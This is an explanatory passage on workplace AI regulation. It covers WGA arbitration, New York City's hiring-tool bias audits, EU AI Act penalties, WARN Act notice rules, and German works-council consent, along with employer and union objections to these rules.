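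Hollywood's writers also rely on arbitration. Their new contract adds five arbitrators in Los Angeles, replacing four who were removed, and provides for another five in New York. After members approved it, Tom Fontana, president of the union's eastern branch, told the WGA's press office that the union would now turn to enforcement. Enforcement will be difficult because writers can seldom prove that a draft from a studio came from an AI system.

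Government enforcement has a weaker record. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. The city agency in charge checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The EU's duties for high-risk AI carry fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, but they don't start until December 2027, so nobody knows how strictly national authorities will apply them.

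The penalty for breaking the WARN Act is small. An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits, and workers have to sue to collect it. An employer that gives full notice also pays 60 days' wages, though it gets some work in return, so breaking the law can cost little more than obeying it.

### What employers and unions object to

Employers mainly complain that the rules cover harmless tools as well as dangerous ones. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, gave this reason for vetoing the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have required notices even for very simple software. German employers similarly object that if a works council must consent to any system that could record behaviour, a translation tool may need the same negotiation as software that times employees' breaks. A small firm has no legal department to tell harmless tools from dangerous ones, and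 a new version of an assistant can come out before negotiations over the old one end.

This is a fair criticism of rules that treat every tool alike, but employers can avoid much of the delay with a general agreement like Deutsche Telekom's. vbw's *Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung zur Nutzung von KI* (2026), a model agreement from Bavarian employers, covers all AI systems as the AI Act defines them. Bitkom's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026), from the technology industry's association, and HUMAINE's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), from a publicly funded research centre in Bochum, are guides to the main clauses. Dropping the consent rule for tools that are merely capable of monitoring staff would also save time, but staff would then have to trust the employer never to use the records, and Meta's recordings of its employees show how that trust can fail.

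Unions object that most of these rights let workers hear about a decision but not change it. An employer can satisfy the AI Act with a message to staff, and the WARN Act with a letter. Even in Germany, the works council's right of consent is about monitoring, so the council has to use that right to bargain for promises about jobs. The German union federation DGB wants new and clearer rules on co-determination for AI. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a set of policy proposals published at Oxford, recommends strengthening information and consultation rights, requiring employers to assess the effects of management software in advance, and banning automated dismissal.

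Employers reply that a right to veto automation would protect today's jobs but hurt firms that compete with foreign rivals. That argument is stronger against a veto than against notice, training or severance, which leave the decision to the employer but make it bear more of the cost. The Las Vegas casinos accepted all three. But only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, so very few people in exposed office jobs have a contract with these protections.
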